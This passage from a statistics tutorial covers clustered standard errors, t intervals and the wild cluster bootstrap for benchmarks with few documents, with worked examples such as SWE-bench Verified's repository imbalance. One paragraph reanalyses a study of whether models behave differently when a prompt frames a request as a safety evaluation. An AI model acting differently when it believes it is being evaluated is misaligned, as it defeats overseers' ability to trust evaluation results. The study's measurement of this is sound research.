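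Some evaluators adjust the variance for the small number of documents but not the critical value. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for long inputs, and two of its nine components have several questions about the same base text. For these two, Huang and colleagues calculate a clustered variance that includes the factor K/(K − 1), where K is the number of base texts, but they use 1.96 for all their intervals. If a component had ten base texts of equal weight, its interval would have about 92% coverage. The effect on the overall score's interval should be smaller, because that score also depends on seven components whose questions Huang and colleagues treat as independent.

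Software can introduce the same error. The statistics program Stata uses t(G − 1) by default for linear regression with clustered standard errors. But its command for logistic regression uses the normal distribution, as does the R package sandwich (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2024, *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Binary Response Models*). Logistic regression is a natural choice for right-or-wrong answers, so an evaluator who switches to it may get the narrower interval without noticing.

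### More documents or more questions

The t interval is exact only if document averages are normal. Real averages are never exactly normal, so the interval is an approximation. Econometricians have studied two ways this approximation could improve as a dataset grows.

In the first, the number of clusters increases without limit. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the sum of the cluster totals must then approach a normal distribution, and the sum of their estimated squares must approach the true variance. Both follow if no cluster dominates the sample. When all questions on a document share a common shock and documents are similar in size, this means the largest document's share of the questions must shrink towards zero. If documents are equal in size, this share is 1/G, however many questions each has. In the limit the multiplier is 1.96, but the multiplier from t(G − 1) converges to the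 same value and is safer when G is finite.

The other theory seems better suited to small benchmarks. Bester, Conley and Hansen (2011), in *Inference with dependent data using cluster covariance estimators*, keep the number of clusters fixed and let the number of observations in each cluster grow. They show that the t statistic based on CV1 then approaches t(G − 1), so the number of clusters serves as the sample size. This would justify the t interval for five documents if each had enough questions.

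However, the proof requires clusters of equal size and correlations that fade quickly within each cluster. Fading correlations are plausible for a long time series cut into blocks, where distant observations are almost independent, but not for a document that is hard throughout. With a constant correlation ρ between questions on the same document, the variance of r_g/√m is roughly σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which grows without limit as m increases, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply within the document. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the theory excludes even the simplest model of a shared cluster effect.

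Asking more questions about a document brings ȳ_g closer to the model's true accuracy on that document, but not to μ. In the first section's example, with 25 questions per document and a ρ of 0.2, 86% of the variance in document averages comes from differences between documents. Whether the averages are normally distributed therefore depends mainly on how difficulty varies across documents, which extra questions can't change.

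A related approach does not require all documents to be equally variable. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *T-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, propose estimating the quantity of interest separately in each group and applying an ordinary t test to the estimates. They rely on Bakirov and Székely's theorem that if the estimates are independent and normal with the same mean, unequal variances can only lower the false positive rate of a two-sided t test at the 5% level or below. For example, if one document average varies and all the others equal μ exactly, the t statistic is always 1 or −1, so the test never rejects.

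This result is useful for benchmarks because some documents produce more erratic scores than others, but it still requires normal estimates. In *Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters*, a later paper on comparisons between groups, Ibragimov and Müller (2016) again assume that each cluster yields an approximately unbiased and normal estimate. Their approach faces the same objection as that of Bester and colleagues if the estimates are normal because each document has many questions, but not if document difficulty is itself roughly normal.

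For the t interval to work well, it matters more that the distribution of document averages is symmetric than that it is close to normal. Suppose a model scores either 50% or 90% on each document, with equal probability, which is symmetric but far from normal. With six documents, the t interval misses the true average of 70% only if all six scores are the same. This happens in 1 of 32 samples, so the interval's coverage is 96.9%. Skewed distributions make the coverage much less accurate.

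### What adjusted degrees of freedom add

G − 1 is the right number of degrees of freedom for equal documents. In other cases, the variance estimate can be much less stable than G − 1 suggests. Under normality, it behaves like a weighted sum of independent squared normal variables, with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Bell and McCaffrey proposed an adjustment in 2002 that replaces this sum with a single scaled χ² variable. Matching the mean and the variance gives

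K = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

degrees of freedom. The weights depend on the unknown correlations, so the usual practice is to calculate them as if all observations were independent and equally variable.

For an average over documents of equal size, G − 1 of the weights are equal and the last is zero, so K is G − 1 and the adjustment has no effect. If one of six documents supplies half of the questions and the other five supply a tenth each, K for CV2 falls from 5 to 2.8, and the multiplier rises from 2.57 to about 3.3. The R package clubSandwich implements the adjustment. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2018) extends it to tests of several coefficients at once.

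In *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, the econometrician Bruce Hansen (2025) combines a similar adjustment with a more cautious standard error. Hansen's jackknife omits the factor (G − 1)/G in CV3, and he proves that the resulting variance estimate is never too small on average, for any cluster sizes and any pattern of correlation within clusters. The expected value of CV1 or CV2, by contrast, can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the true variance when a single cluster dominates the estimate, even if there are many clusters. If the errors are normal, an interval of 1.96 of Hansen's standard errors on either side of the estimate has at least 70% coverage, while the corresponding lower bound for CV1 is zero.

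When documents are equal, this caution makes Hansen's variance estimate too large by a factor of G/(G − 1). In the six-document example, the standard error is 8.1 points instead of 7.4. But Hansen also divides the half-width by a scale factor a, and for equal documents a² is exactly G/(G − 1), so the half-width is 19.0 points, the same as for the t interval on document averages.

The adjustments matter for other quantities, even when clusters have the same number of observations. Hansen simulated regressions with six clusters of ten observations and measured the coverage of intervals for a slope. In the hardest design, a few observations had extreme values of the explanatory variable and larger errors. CV1 with t(5) had 57% coverage in that design. Replacing CV1 with Hansen's jackknife raised coverage to 89%, and then adjusting the degrees of freedom and scale raised it to 93%. In the easiest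 design, CV1 had 91% coverage and the fully adjusted interval had 96%.

MacKinnon reaches a similar ranking from other simulations. With t(G − 1), CV3 is more reliable than CV2, which is more reliable than CV1, except in a few cases where CV3 is too cautious. MacKinnon thinks the best methods without a bootstrap are those that adjust both the scale and the degrees of freedom, so an evaluator who fits a regression to benchmark results should use one of them. For a plain average over equal documents, the t interval doesn't need these adjustments, and its weakness is that it assumes normality.

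### Scores near 0 or 100%

That assumption is least plausible when a model gets nearly everything right, because most document averages are then at or just below 100% and a few may be far lower. Suppose a model answers every question correctly on 90% of documents and half of the questions on the other 10%, the difficult ones, so its true accuracy is 95%. A benchmark of ten documents has a 35% chance of including no difficult ones. All ten averages are then 100%, s is zero, and the interval is the single point 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. The interval also misses in the rare case that at least five of the ten documents are difficult. Its coverage is therefore 65%, even though the calculation uses t(9).

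The t distribution requires s̄ and its standard error to be independent, and they no longer are. When a benchmark happens to contain few difficult documents, the score is too high and the standard error is too small. As a result, when the interval misses the true score, it is nearly always too high. For scores near 0%, it tends to be too low instead.

This is one reason why no fixed number of clusters is always enough. Economists have an old rule of thumb, which Angrist and Pischke mentioned partly in jest in 2008, that 42 clusters are enough. For equal documents with normal averages, 42 is more than enough, since the t interval is already exact for two. But suppose the model fails on half of the questions in one document out of 50, so that its true accuracy is 99%. A benchmark of 42 documents has a 43% chance of containing no such document, and the coverage of the t interval is 57%. Coverage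 depends on the expected number of difficult documents in the benchmark, which is less than one here.

MacKinnon and colleagues reject the rule mainly because clusters may differ in size or in their influence on the estimate. In their experience, CV1 with t(G − 1) can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Hansen's simulations show that the effect of skewness can also persist as the number of clusters grows. When the size of the errors depended on a normally distributed explanatory variable, the fully adjusted interval had 94 to 95% coverage with normal errors. With strongly skewed errors, coverage was 90% for six clusters, 89% for 12, 90% for 40 and 92% for 100. Those figures are for a slope, where positive and negative values of the explanatory variable cancel out some of the skewness, which doesn't happen with a plain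 average.

Document averages can also be identical by chance when scores are not extreme. If a model answers 19 of 20 questions correctly on each of five documents, every version of the clustered standard error is zero, while the naive one is 2.2 points. A clustered standard error below the naive one is usually due to noise. With five documents and no correlation within them, the clustered standard error is the smaller one about 59% of the time. Reporting the larger standard error is a sensible precaution unless there is a reason to expect negative correlation within documents.

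When the model makes no mistakes, both standard errors are zero, but the evaluator can still calculate a lower limit for its accuracy. Let p be the share of all documents on which the model would answer every question correctly. The probability that G sampled documents are all perfect is p^G, which is below 5% if p is less than 0.05^(1/G), or 74% for ten documents. Accuracy on the other documents can't be negative, so overall accuracy is at least p. With ten perfect documents, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the model's accuracy is above 74%. With 42, the limit is 93%. These limits are valid for any distribution of scores, provided that the documents are drawn independently.

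A smaller problem is that a t interval can extend beyond 100%, which logistic regression prevents. If a model scores 100% on nine documents of equal size and 50% on the tenth, the t interval runs from 84% to 106%. A logistic regression without explanatory variables estimates the log-odds of a correct answer as ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, with a clustered standard error of 1.05. Using t(9) and converting the limits back to percentages gives an interval from 64% to 99.5%. Logistic regression doesn't help if the benchmark happens to contain no difficult documents, because the log-odds are infinite when every answer is correct.

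The jackknife can fail even before that point. In the same example, leaving out the one document with errors makes the remaining answers all correct, so the log-odds for that subsample are infinite. MacKinnon and colleagues warn about this problem in their paper on binary outcomes and advise that software either report that it could not compute the variance or leave out the affected subsample and say so. For this benchmark, the second option would be badly misleading because the other nine subsamples all contain the difficult document and give the same estimate.

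Ceiling effects are less of a problem when comparing two models. If the models are equally good, meaning that swapping them would not change the distribution of results, their paired differences are symmetric around zero, however skewed their scores are. Suppose that on each of ten documents the models have a 60% chance of tying, and otherwise one of them, chosen at random, leads by a fixed number of points. Enumerating all possible outcomes shows that a t(9) test at the 5% level rejects in 4.9% of samples.

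## The wild cluster bootstrap with few documents

The t interval for a paired difference takes its multiplier from the t(G − 1) distribution, which assumes the differences between documents are normally distributed. The wild cluster bootstrap replaces that distribution with one simulated from the benchmark's documents. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed it in 2008 for regressions with few clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend running at least one version of it almost every time, if only to check that simpler methods give a similar answer. For two models and a few documents, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

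### The algorithm for a paired difference

Suppose two models answer the same questions on G documents, and the null hypothesis is that they are equally good on average.

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on every question. Divide the average difference by its clustered standard error (CV1) to get the t statistic, t.
2. Impose the null hypothesis. If the true average difference is zero, each question's difference is already its deviation from the truth, so nothing needs subtracting. Add up the differences on each document to get the document totals.
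3. Draw one random weight per document, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and multiply the document's total by it.
4. Treat the new totals as if they came from a real benchmark, and recompute the average, its clustered standard error and the t statistic, t*.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The P value is the share of repetitions in which t* is at least as far from zero as t.

All questions on a document get the same weight, which preserves the correlation between them in the simulated data. A separate weight for each question would remove it. The weights have a mean of zero, so the simulated totals average zero, as they should under the null hypothesis. The weights also have a variance of one, so the simulated totals are typically as large as the real ones.

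MacKinnon and colleagues explain intuitively why the bootstrap can work better than a standard distribution. With few clusters, CV1 estimates the variance poorly. It often does so in much the same way for each simulated dataset, so the simulated t statistics differ from the standard distribution in roughly the same way as the real one.

### Six documents and 64 sign patterns

Suppose six documents have the same number of questions, and one model leads the other by 12, 8, 6, 5, 3 and −2 percentage points on them. The average lead is 5.3 points with a standard error of 1.9, so t is 2.77. The normal distribution gives a P value of about 0.006, and the t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives 0.039.

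There are only 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign a sign to each document, so an evaluator can go through all of them instead of drawing at random. Let S be the sum of the six differences and Q the sum of their squares. For equal documents,

t² = (G − 1)S² / (GQ − S²)

Flipping signs does not change Q, so t* is far from zero exactly when S is. The evaluator can therefore ignore the standard error and compare sums.

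The observed sum is 32. The largest possible sum is 36, which occurs when the −2 becomes +2. Changing any other sign lowers the sum by at least 6, so no other pattern has a sum of 32 or more. Reversing every sign in these two patterns gives sums of −32 and −36. Four of the 64 patterns therefore have a sum of at least 32 in absolute value, and the P value is 4/64 = 0.0625.

Two of those four are the observed pattern and its mirror image, which only tie with the observed result. MacKinnon's formula for the bootstrap P value counts only simulated statistics strictly larger than the observed one, which gives 2/64 = 0.031. Whether the result is significant at the 5% level therefore depends on how ties are treated.

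### When sign flips are exact

*Life After Bootstrap* (Toulis, 2019) treats this kind of procedure as a randomization test, an idea that goes back to Ronald Fisher in the 1930s. Suppose the document totals are independent and each has a distribution symmetric around zero. A total of +12 is then as likely as −12. Given the sizes of the six totals, all 64 sign patterns are equally likely, so the chance that the observed pattern ranks among the most extreme 5% is at most 5%. This argument requires neither normality nor a large number of documents, and it allows some documents to be much more variable than others.

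Imposing the null hypothesis is essential to this argument because the test requires the true errors, which are normally unknown. Toulis points out that they are known when the hypothesis fixes every coefficient in the model. A plain average is a model with one coefficient, so the hypothesis that the average difference is zero fixes the whole model, and under that hypothesis the errors are the observed differences. In a regression with other coefficients, the evaluator has to estimate those first and flip the signs of the residuals, which usually makes the test approximate.

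Symmetry is a natural assumption if the null hypothesis is that the models are interchangeable, because swapping them would reverse every sign. It is less natural if the hypothesis is only that their averages are equal. Suppose one model leads by 1 point on 90% of documents and trails by 9 points on the other 10%, so that the true average difference is zero. A benchmark of ten documents has a 35% chance of including none on which that model trails. All ten differences are then +1, and the P value is 2/1,024. The test therefore rejects a true hypothesis about 35% of the time. Tests of a single model's score can fail in the same way when the score is close to 0 or 100%, so sign flips don't solve the problem that skewed scores cause for the t interval.

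### Theory for a fixed number of clusters

Without exact symmetry, the wild cluster bootstrap is only approximate. According to MacKinnon, the general proof of its validity relies on the number of clusters growing without limit. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021) instead keep the number of clusters fixed and let each cluster grow. They require the scaled total of each cluster's errors to approach a normal distribution centred on zero, independently of the other clusters. Because that distribution is symmetric, flipping the signs of these totals leaves their distribution unchanged in the limit, even if the variances differ between clusters.

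They also require the clusters to be alike in their explanatory variables. In Toulis's summary, the matrix X′X (the sums of squares and products of the explanatory variables) must have a similar form within each cluster and in the whole population. Canay and colleagues show that the usual version of the test, which divides the estimate by its standard error, may still reject slightly too often. With G clusters, the excess is at most 2^(1 − G), which is 3.1 percentage points for six clusters and 0.2 for ten.

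For a plain average, X′X is the number of questions, so it has the same form in every document, however long. One of Toulis's theorems then implies that the sign-flip test is exact for documents of any size, provided the totals are symmetric around zero.

Documents of unequal length can violate these conditions in two ways. In a regression that also adjusts for a variable such as question length, long and short documents usually contain different mixes of questions, so X′X no longer has the same form across documents. For a plain average, the symmetry condition can fail. If one model does better on a few very long documents and the other on many short ones, the document totals can average zero and still be badly skewed.

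Adding questions to a document need not make its total normally distributed. This objection applies to the normality condition as well as to Bester and colleagues' theory of the t interval. For a paired difference, it is therefore safer to rely on the symmetry that holds when the two models are interchangeable than on documents being long.

### Why five documents can't reach 5%

With five documents there are 32 sign patterns. The result most favourable to rejection is one model leading on all five. The observed pattern and its mirror image then make up 2/32 = 0.0625 of the patterns, so the test can never reject at the 5% level if ties count towards the P value. If ties don't count, the P value for this result is zero, and the test rejects whenever all five signs agree, which happens in 6.25% of samples under the null hypothesis.

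The table shows how both conventions perform when the differences are symmetric and no two patterns tie by accident. The last two columns are exact rejection rates for a test at the 5% level.

| Documents | Sign patterns | Smallest P value, ties counted | Rejection rate, ties counted | Rejection rate, ties not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 | 0% | 6.3% |
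| 6 | 64 | 0.031 | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 | 4.9% | 5.1% |

Counting ties is the only convention that guarantees a rejection rate of 5% or less. From about eight documents, the choice hardly matters.

With six documents, the test that counts ties rejects only if one model leads on every document, however large the leads are. If the differences are 12, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 0.1 points, the P value is 0.031. Changing the last difference to −0.1 raises it to 0.0625. The t(5) P value is about 0.02 in both cases. The t test makes better use of the sizes of the differences, but only by assuming normality.

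Documents on which the models tie make the problem worse, because flipping the sign of a zero difference changes nothing. If the models tie on six of ten documents, only four signs matter and the smallest possible P value is 0.125. In the previous section's example of ten documents with a 60% chance of a tie on each, the t(9) test rejected in 4.9% of samples. The sign-flip test would reject in about 0.4%, which keeps false positives rare but leaves little power to detect real differences.

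Random draws can hide this discreteness. If an evaluator uses 999 random sign patterns for the six-document example instead of all 64, the P value varies around 0.0625 with a standard deviation of 0.008. About one run in twenty would give a P value below 0.05 by chance. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest 9,999 or 99,999 draws, but with up to 13 documents there are at most 8,192 patterns, so enumerating them all takes less computation. Rounding errors can also break ties at random, so the code should treat statistics that differ only in the last few digits as equal.

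### What Webb's weights repair

The econometrician Matthew Webb proposed different weights for very small numbers of clusters. Each document gets ±√0.5, ±1 or ±√1.5, with all six values equally likely. These weights have a mean of zero and a variance of one, like the ±1 weights, but they give five documents 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations instead of 32. MacKinnon considers ±1 the best choice unless the number of clusters is very small, and cites Webb's work for that exception.

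Suppose a benchmark has only the first five documents of the example, with differences of 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3 points. With ±1 weights, the P value is 0.0625 if ties count and zero if they don't. With all 7,776 combinations of Webb's weights, it is 0.025 if ties count and 0.024 if they don't. Webb's weights remove the gaps between possible P values and make the treatment of ties unimportant. The t(4) distribution gives a P value of 0.011.

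The new weights don't make the test exact. Symmetry implies that +12 and −12 are equally likely, but not how likely a difference of 12 × √1.5 ≈ 14.7 is. Suppose the five differences always have the sizes 12, 8, 6, 5 and 3, with random signs. Webb's version then rejects exactly when all five signs agree, which happens 6.25% of the time. For other sizes, such as one large difference and four tiny ones, it may not reject even if all signs agree. The average rejection rate over many benchmarks may be close to 5%, but this depends on how the sizes vary.

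No choice of weights can avoid this. If symmetry is the only assumption, each sign pattern across five documents has probability 1/32 for any given sizes. A two-sided test that rejects one pattern also rejects the pattern with every sign flipped, so it must either never reject or, for some distributions, reject at least 6.25% of the time.

### Turning the test into an interval

A confidence interval contains every value that the test doesn't reject. To find it, the evaluator picks a possible average difference μ₀, subtracts it from the difference on every question, and runs the sign-flip test on the new totals. The evaluator then repeats this with higher and lower values of μ₀ to find where the P value crosses 0.05. Each μ₀ needs its own set of simulated data because the data are simulated under the null hypothesis. The Stata package boottest does all this quickly.

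With six equal documents and ties counted, the test rejects μ₀ only when all six differences lie on the same side of it. The 95% interval therefore extends from the smallest difference to the largest, which is −2 to 12 points in the example. If ties don't count, it extends from the average of the two smallest differences to the average of the two largest, which is 0.5 to 10 points. Under symmetry, the wider interval has 96.9% coverage and the narrower one has 93.75%.

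With five documents and ties counted, the 95% interval is infinitely long because the test rejects no value. An evaluator can give more information by reporting the range from the smallest to the largest per-document difference, labelled with its actual confidence level rather than 95%. This range misses the true average only if all the differences fall on the same side of it, so under symmetry its coverage with G documents is 1 − 2^(1 − G), which is 87.5% for four documents and 93.75% for five.

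### Restricted, unrestricted and score-adjusted versions

The algorithm above is called the restricted wild cluster bootstrap because it imposes the null hypothesis on the simulated data. The unrestricted version first subtracts the observed average from each question's difference, then applies the random weights to the document totals of these residuals. Its t* measures how far the simulated average is from the observed one, so one set of simulated data works for every μ₀. To get the interval, the evaluator finds the 2.5% and 97.5% points of t*, multiplies each by the standard error and subtracts the results from the observed average.

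The unrestricted bootstrap, though convenient, can give misleading P values when documents are few. In the six-document example, the residuals are 6.7, 2.7, 0.7, −0.3, −2.3 and −7.3 points. The largest t* from any sign pattern is 2.73, below the observed 2.77, so the unrestricted P value is exactly zero, while the restricted one is 0.0625. Residuals around the observed average always sum to zero, so they can't behave like six independent errors, and the argument for exactness fails. MacKinnon notes that imposing the null hypothesis often improves bootstrap tests in small samples.

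| Method | P value | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CV1 with the normal distribution | 0.006 | 1.6 to 9.1 |
| CV1 with t(5) | 0.039 | 0.4 to 10.3 |
| Unrestricted bootstrap, ±1 weights | 0 | 0.5 to 10.2 |
| Restricted bootstrap, ties not counted | 0.031 | 0.5 to 10.0 |
| Restricted bootstrap, ties counted | 0.0625 | −2.0 to 12.0 |

For regressions, the bootstrap also has classic and score-adjusted versions. Fitting a regression shrinks the residuals, especially in clusters that strongly influence the estimates. The classic versions multiply these shrunken residual totals by random weights. The score-adjusted versions first undo part of the shrinkage, using the same leave-one-cluster-out estimates as CV3. Economists abbreviate the restricted pair as WCR-C and WCR-S, and the unrestricted pair as WCU-C and WCU-S. MacKinnon reports that the score-adjusted versions perform better in many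 cases and take almost no extra computing time. Another variant also uses the CV3 standard error in the t statistic, but it takes much more computing time and isn't consistently better.

For a plain average, the restricted versions are identical, because the null hypothesis fixes the only coefficient and leaves no shrinkage to undo. In the unrestricted version, the adjustment divides each document's residual total by 1 − w_g, where w_g is the document's share of the questions. When every document has the same number of questions, this multiplies all the totals by the same number and leaves t* unchanged. An evaluator who only wants to compare two average scores can therefore ignore the distinction, but it matters in a regression with several explanatory variables.

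### Resampling whole documents

Many evaluators use "cluster bootstrap" to mean a different method, which economists call the pairs cluster bootstrap. They draw G documents at random, with replacement, from the benchmark's G documents, recompute the average, and repeat. This method works with almost any statistic, including the coefficients of a logistic regression, while the wild cluster bootstrap is designed for linear regression.

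The simplest interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled averages, but it is too narrow when there are few documents. If documents are equal in size, the variance of a resampled average is the sum of the document averages' squared deviations from the observed average, divided by G². This is the uncorrected estimate V₀ from the previous section, so the interval's coverage should be close to that of an interval using V₀ and a multiplier of 1.96, which is about 87% for six documents with normally distributed averages. In the example, the standard deviation of the resampled averages is 1.76 points, compared with a CV1 standard error of 1.93 points.

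A better version calculates a t statistic for each resample and uses the distribution of those statistics. But with few documents, some resamples contain only one or two different documents. This happens in about one resample in ten when an evaluator draws five documents from five with replacement. If the documents in such a resample have similar scores, the standard error is tiny and the t statistic is enormous. The P value can then become very large, or depend on how the software handles resamples with a standard error of zero.

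Documents with different numbers of questions add another difficulty, because the total number of questions changes from one resample to the next. MacKinnon describes this bootstrap's performance in simulations as mediocre and says the wild cluster bootstrap often works better.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller reached the same conclusion in their original paper. They simulated regressions with between 5 and 30 clusters, including placebo experiments with real earnings data. In settings where standard tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis more than 10% of the time, their bootstrap methods could reduce the rate to about 5%. Resampling clusters should work well in principle, but they found that the wild cluster bootstrap performed better in practice.

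### Three applications from 2026

Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) used the restricted bootstrap in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked eight models whether men or women usually perform each of 22 jobs and household tasks, then had the models write media scripts featuring a person in that role. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the scripts were 0.72 points more male than the direct answers. They clustered the 37,707 responses by role, which gave only 22 clusters. The P value rose from 0.0002 with the normal distribution to 0.0018 with the bootstrap, using 4,999 draws of ±1 weights and counting ties.

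Most of this increase comes from dropping the normal distribution. For the t statistic of −3.69, a t distribution with 21 degrees of freedom gives a P value of about 0.0014. The bootstrap P value of 0.0018 corresponds to nine of the 4,999 draws, so the difference between the two could easily be simulation noise. A simpler analysis, a t test on the 22 average shifts that Kazemi and colleagues published (one per role), gives a similar P value of about 0.003.

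The choice mattered more in a robustness check that reduced the direct answers to three categories to match the coding of the scripts. The P value was 0.044 with the normal distribution, 0.053 with the bootstrap, and about 0.057 with t(21). With roughly equal clusters, the bootstrap and the t distribution agree closely with each other but not with the normal distribution.

In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes a request as part of a safety evaluation. Their pilot study had 20 requests, each with many generated responses. They used a logistic regression to compare the base version of OLMo-3 with the version trained to follow instructions. The effect of the evaluation wording on harmful responses differed between the two versions with a P value of 0.025. When they resampled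 the 20 requests as whole clusters and recalculated the t statistic, the P value rose to 0.18. For refusals, the P value rose only from 0.050 to 0.062.

Burnat and Davidson attribute the jump to unstable standard errors, a known problem when an outcome is rare. They point out that 99.5% of the resamples gave an effect in the same direction, and they kept the P value of 0.025 as their main result. But the instability reflects a real lack of information. Of the instruction-trained model's 48 harmful responses, 29 came from a single request, which a resample of 20 requests has a 36% chance of leaving out. The 99.5% figure isn't reassuring, because it comes from the spread of the resampled estimates, which tends to be too narrow with few clusters. Even without a bootstrap, 0.025 is too low, since a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom gives about 0.036 for the same statistic. These data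 provide only weak evidence of a difference.

In a second result from the same study, most clusters tied. For the instruction-trained model, the evaluation wording lowered the rate of harmful responses on six requests, raised it on none and made no difference on the other 14. Burnat and Davidson report a P value of 0.024 from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size. Only six signs can change, so an exact two-sided test based on sign flips gives 2/64 = 0.031. The result is still significant, but it depends on six requests instead of 20. If a single request had gone in the other direction, the P value would have risen to at least 0.03, and usually above 0.05.

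The third application uses data on students rather than language-model scores. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied how long students spent on online maths problems before and after the release of ChatGPT. They clustered by topic and found that times fell much faster for word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, than for graph problems. In three analyses, ordinary clustered standard errors gave P values below 0.001, as did randomly reassigning the "word problem" label. The restricted wild cluster bootstrap gave P values of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.496.

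Rismanchian and colleagues dismiss the bootstrap results as uninformative because, in their view, the regression's separate averages for each topic and quarter absorb nearly all the variation in the explanatory variable. An error in how the software was set up, such as testing the wrong coefficient, seems more likely. If so little variation remained, the ordinary standard errors would be very large, but the estimated effect for college students is six standard errors from zero. Having few clusters can't be the reason either, because the two analyses with P values of 1.00 had 281 and 381 topics. Restricted bootstrap P values can also be far too high when only a few clusters receive a treatment, but these data had well over a hundred topics of each type.

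## Documents of unequal weight and comparisons between groups of documents

Most of the examples so far used documents with equal numbers of questions. Real benchmarks are less even, so the number of documents can be a poor guide to how well the data support a claim about new documents. For example, SWE-bench Verified has 12 repositories, but one of them supplies almost half of the tasks.

### Partial leverage and the effective number of clusters

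A cluster's partial leverage measures how much it contributes to the estimate of one regression coefficient. To calculate it, the evaluator regresses the variable of interest on all the other explanatory variables, squares the residuals, and finds the cluster's share of their total. A plain average has only one explanatory variable, a constant equal to 1 for every question, so a document's partial leverage is its share of the questions, w_g.

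Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald proposed a way to summarise such differences between clusters in 2017. Suppose all question scores have the same variance and ρ is the same in every document. The variance of the total score on document g is then proportional to

v_g = m_g × [1 + (m_g − 1)ρ]

and the effective number of clusters is

G* = (Σ v_g)² / Σ v_g²

If ρ is zero, v_g is the number of questions, and the formula simplifies to 1/Σ w_g², where w_g is a document's share. If the documents are all the same size, G* equals G for any ρ. G* approaches one as a single document comes to dominate.

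The formula has the same form as Bell and McCaffrey's formula for degrees of freedom. If the document totals are normally distributed, the clustered variance estimate varies from sample to sample about as much as it would with G* documents of equal size. In MacKinnon's two examples with 50 clusters, many methods should be reasonably reliable if G* at ρ = 0 is 48.7, but inference is likely to be difficult if it is 11.2.

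### Twelve repositories with the weight of two

The released version of SWE-bench Verified has 231 tasks from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib, 32 from scikit-learn, 22 each from Astropy and xarray, 19 from pytest, 10 from Pylint, 8 from Requests, 2 from seaborn and 1 from Flask. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the five largest repositories account for over 80% of the benchmark, and they consider this a limit on what it can show about software engineering in general. The squares of the 12 counts sum to 64,600, so at ρ = 0 the effective number of clusters is 500²/64,600, or 3.9.

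G* falls quickly as ρ rises. The table shows G* for SWE-bench Verified and two other coding benchmarks at ρ = 0, 0.034 (the median that Qiu measured on SWE-bench Verified) and 1. *TestGenEval* (2024) asks models to write unit tests and uses 11 of the same repositories. SWA-Bench, from *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), draws on 44 repositories, none with more than 42 tasks. The last two rows are hypothetical samples that MacKinnon uses as a contrast.

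| Sample | Clusters | G*, ρ = 0 | G*, ρ = 0.034 | G*, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| TestGenEval | 11 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| SWA-Bench | 44 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 13.7 |
| 19 clusters of 500, one of 10 | 20 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 19 clusters of 500, one of 10,000 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The variance of a repository's total score grows in proportion to its number of tasks if the tasks are independent, but faster if they are correlated, and almost with the square of that number for large repositories. Django has 46% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified, but even a small correlation between tasks in the same repository (ρ = 0.034) makes it account for 76% of the variance of the average score.

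This also biases the usual standard error, because Django pulls the overall average towards its own score. At ρ = 0.034, the expected value of CV1 is only about 55% of the true variance, while that of CV3, the jackknife, is about 113%. But CV3 is still very unstable, because about three quarters of it comes from a single squared term, the effect of leaving out Django.

All this concerns claims about other repositories, for which more Django tasks can make the average less precise. If an evaluator kept only 75 of the 231 Django tasks, chosen at random, the benchmark would shrink from 500 tasks to 344. Yet at ρ = 0.034, the true standard error of the average would fall by about 15%, and G* would rise from 1.7 to 5.0. However, the smaller benchmark gives Django less weight, so the two averages estimate the same quantity only if performance is unrelated to repository size.

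### One very large document

MacKinnon considers two samples of 20 clusters, 19 of which have 500 observations each. In one sample, the last cluster has only 10 observations and hardly matters, so the sample behaves almost like one with 19 equal clusters. MacKinnon suggests at most replacing t(G − 1) with t(G − 2). In the other, the last cluster has 10,000 observations, more than half of the total, and he expects every method to be very unreliable.

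The error in the average then comes mostly from the one large document, and the evaluator can't estimate the size of that error from the other 19 without assuming that the large document resembles them. The sign-flip test for two interchangeable models is a partial exception because it remains valid for documents of any length.

Collecting more documents doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (Chiang, Sasaki and Wang, 2023) studies clusters, here documents, whose sizes follow a power law. The share of clusters larger than t falls in proportion to t^(−α). With α = 1.5, documents with more than 40 questions are one-eighth as common as documents with more than 10. If α is below 2, the variance of the cluster sizes is infinite. As long as α is above 1, the largest document's share of the questions still shrinks as documents accumulate, but its share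 of the variance does not, because that depends on the square of its size. The distribution of the average then doesn't become normal, no matter how many documents are added.

Chiang and colleagues prove that the wild cluster bootstrap and the resampling of whole clusters are both inconsistent in this case, meaning their errors don't disappear as the number of clusters grows. In one illustration, a test at the 5% level with a critical value of 1.96 rejects a true hypothesis 5.3% of the time when α is 1.75, 8.7% when it is 1.5 and 25% when it is 1.25. They also examined 31 articles from two leading economics journals, and a formal test rejected the assumption of a normal limit in 24 of them.

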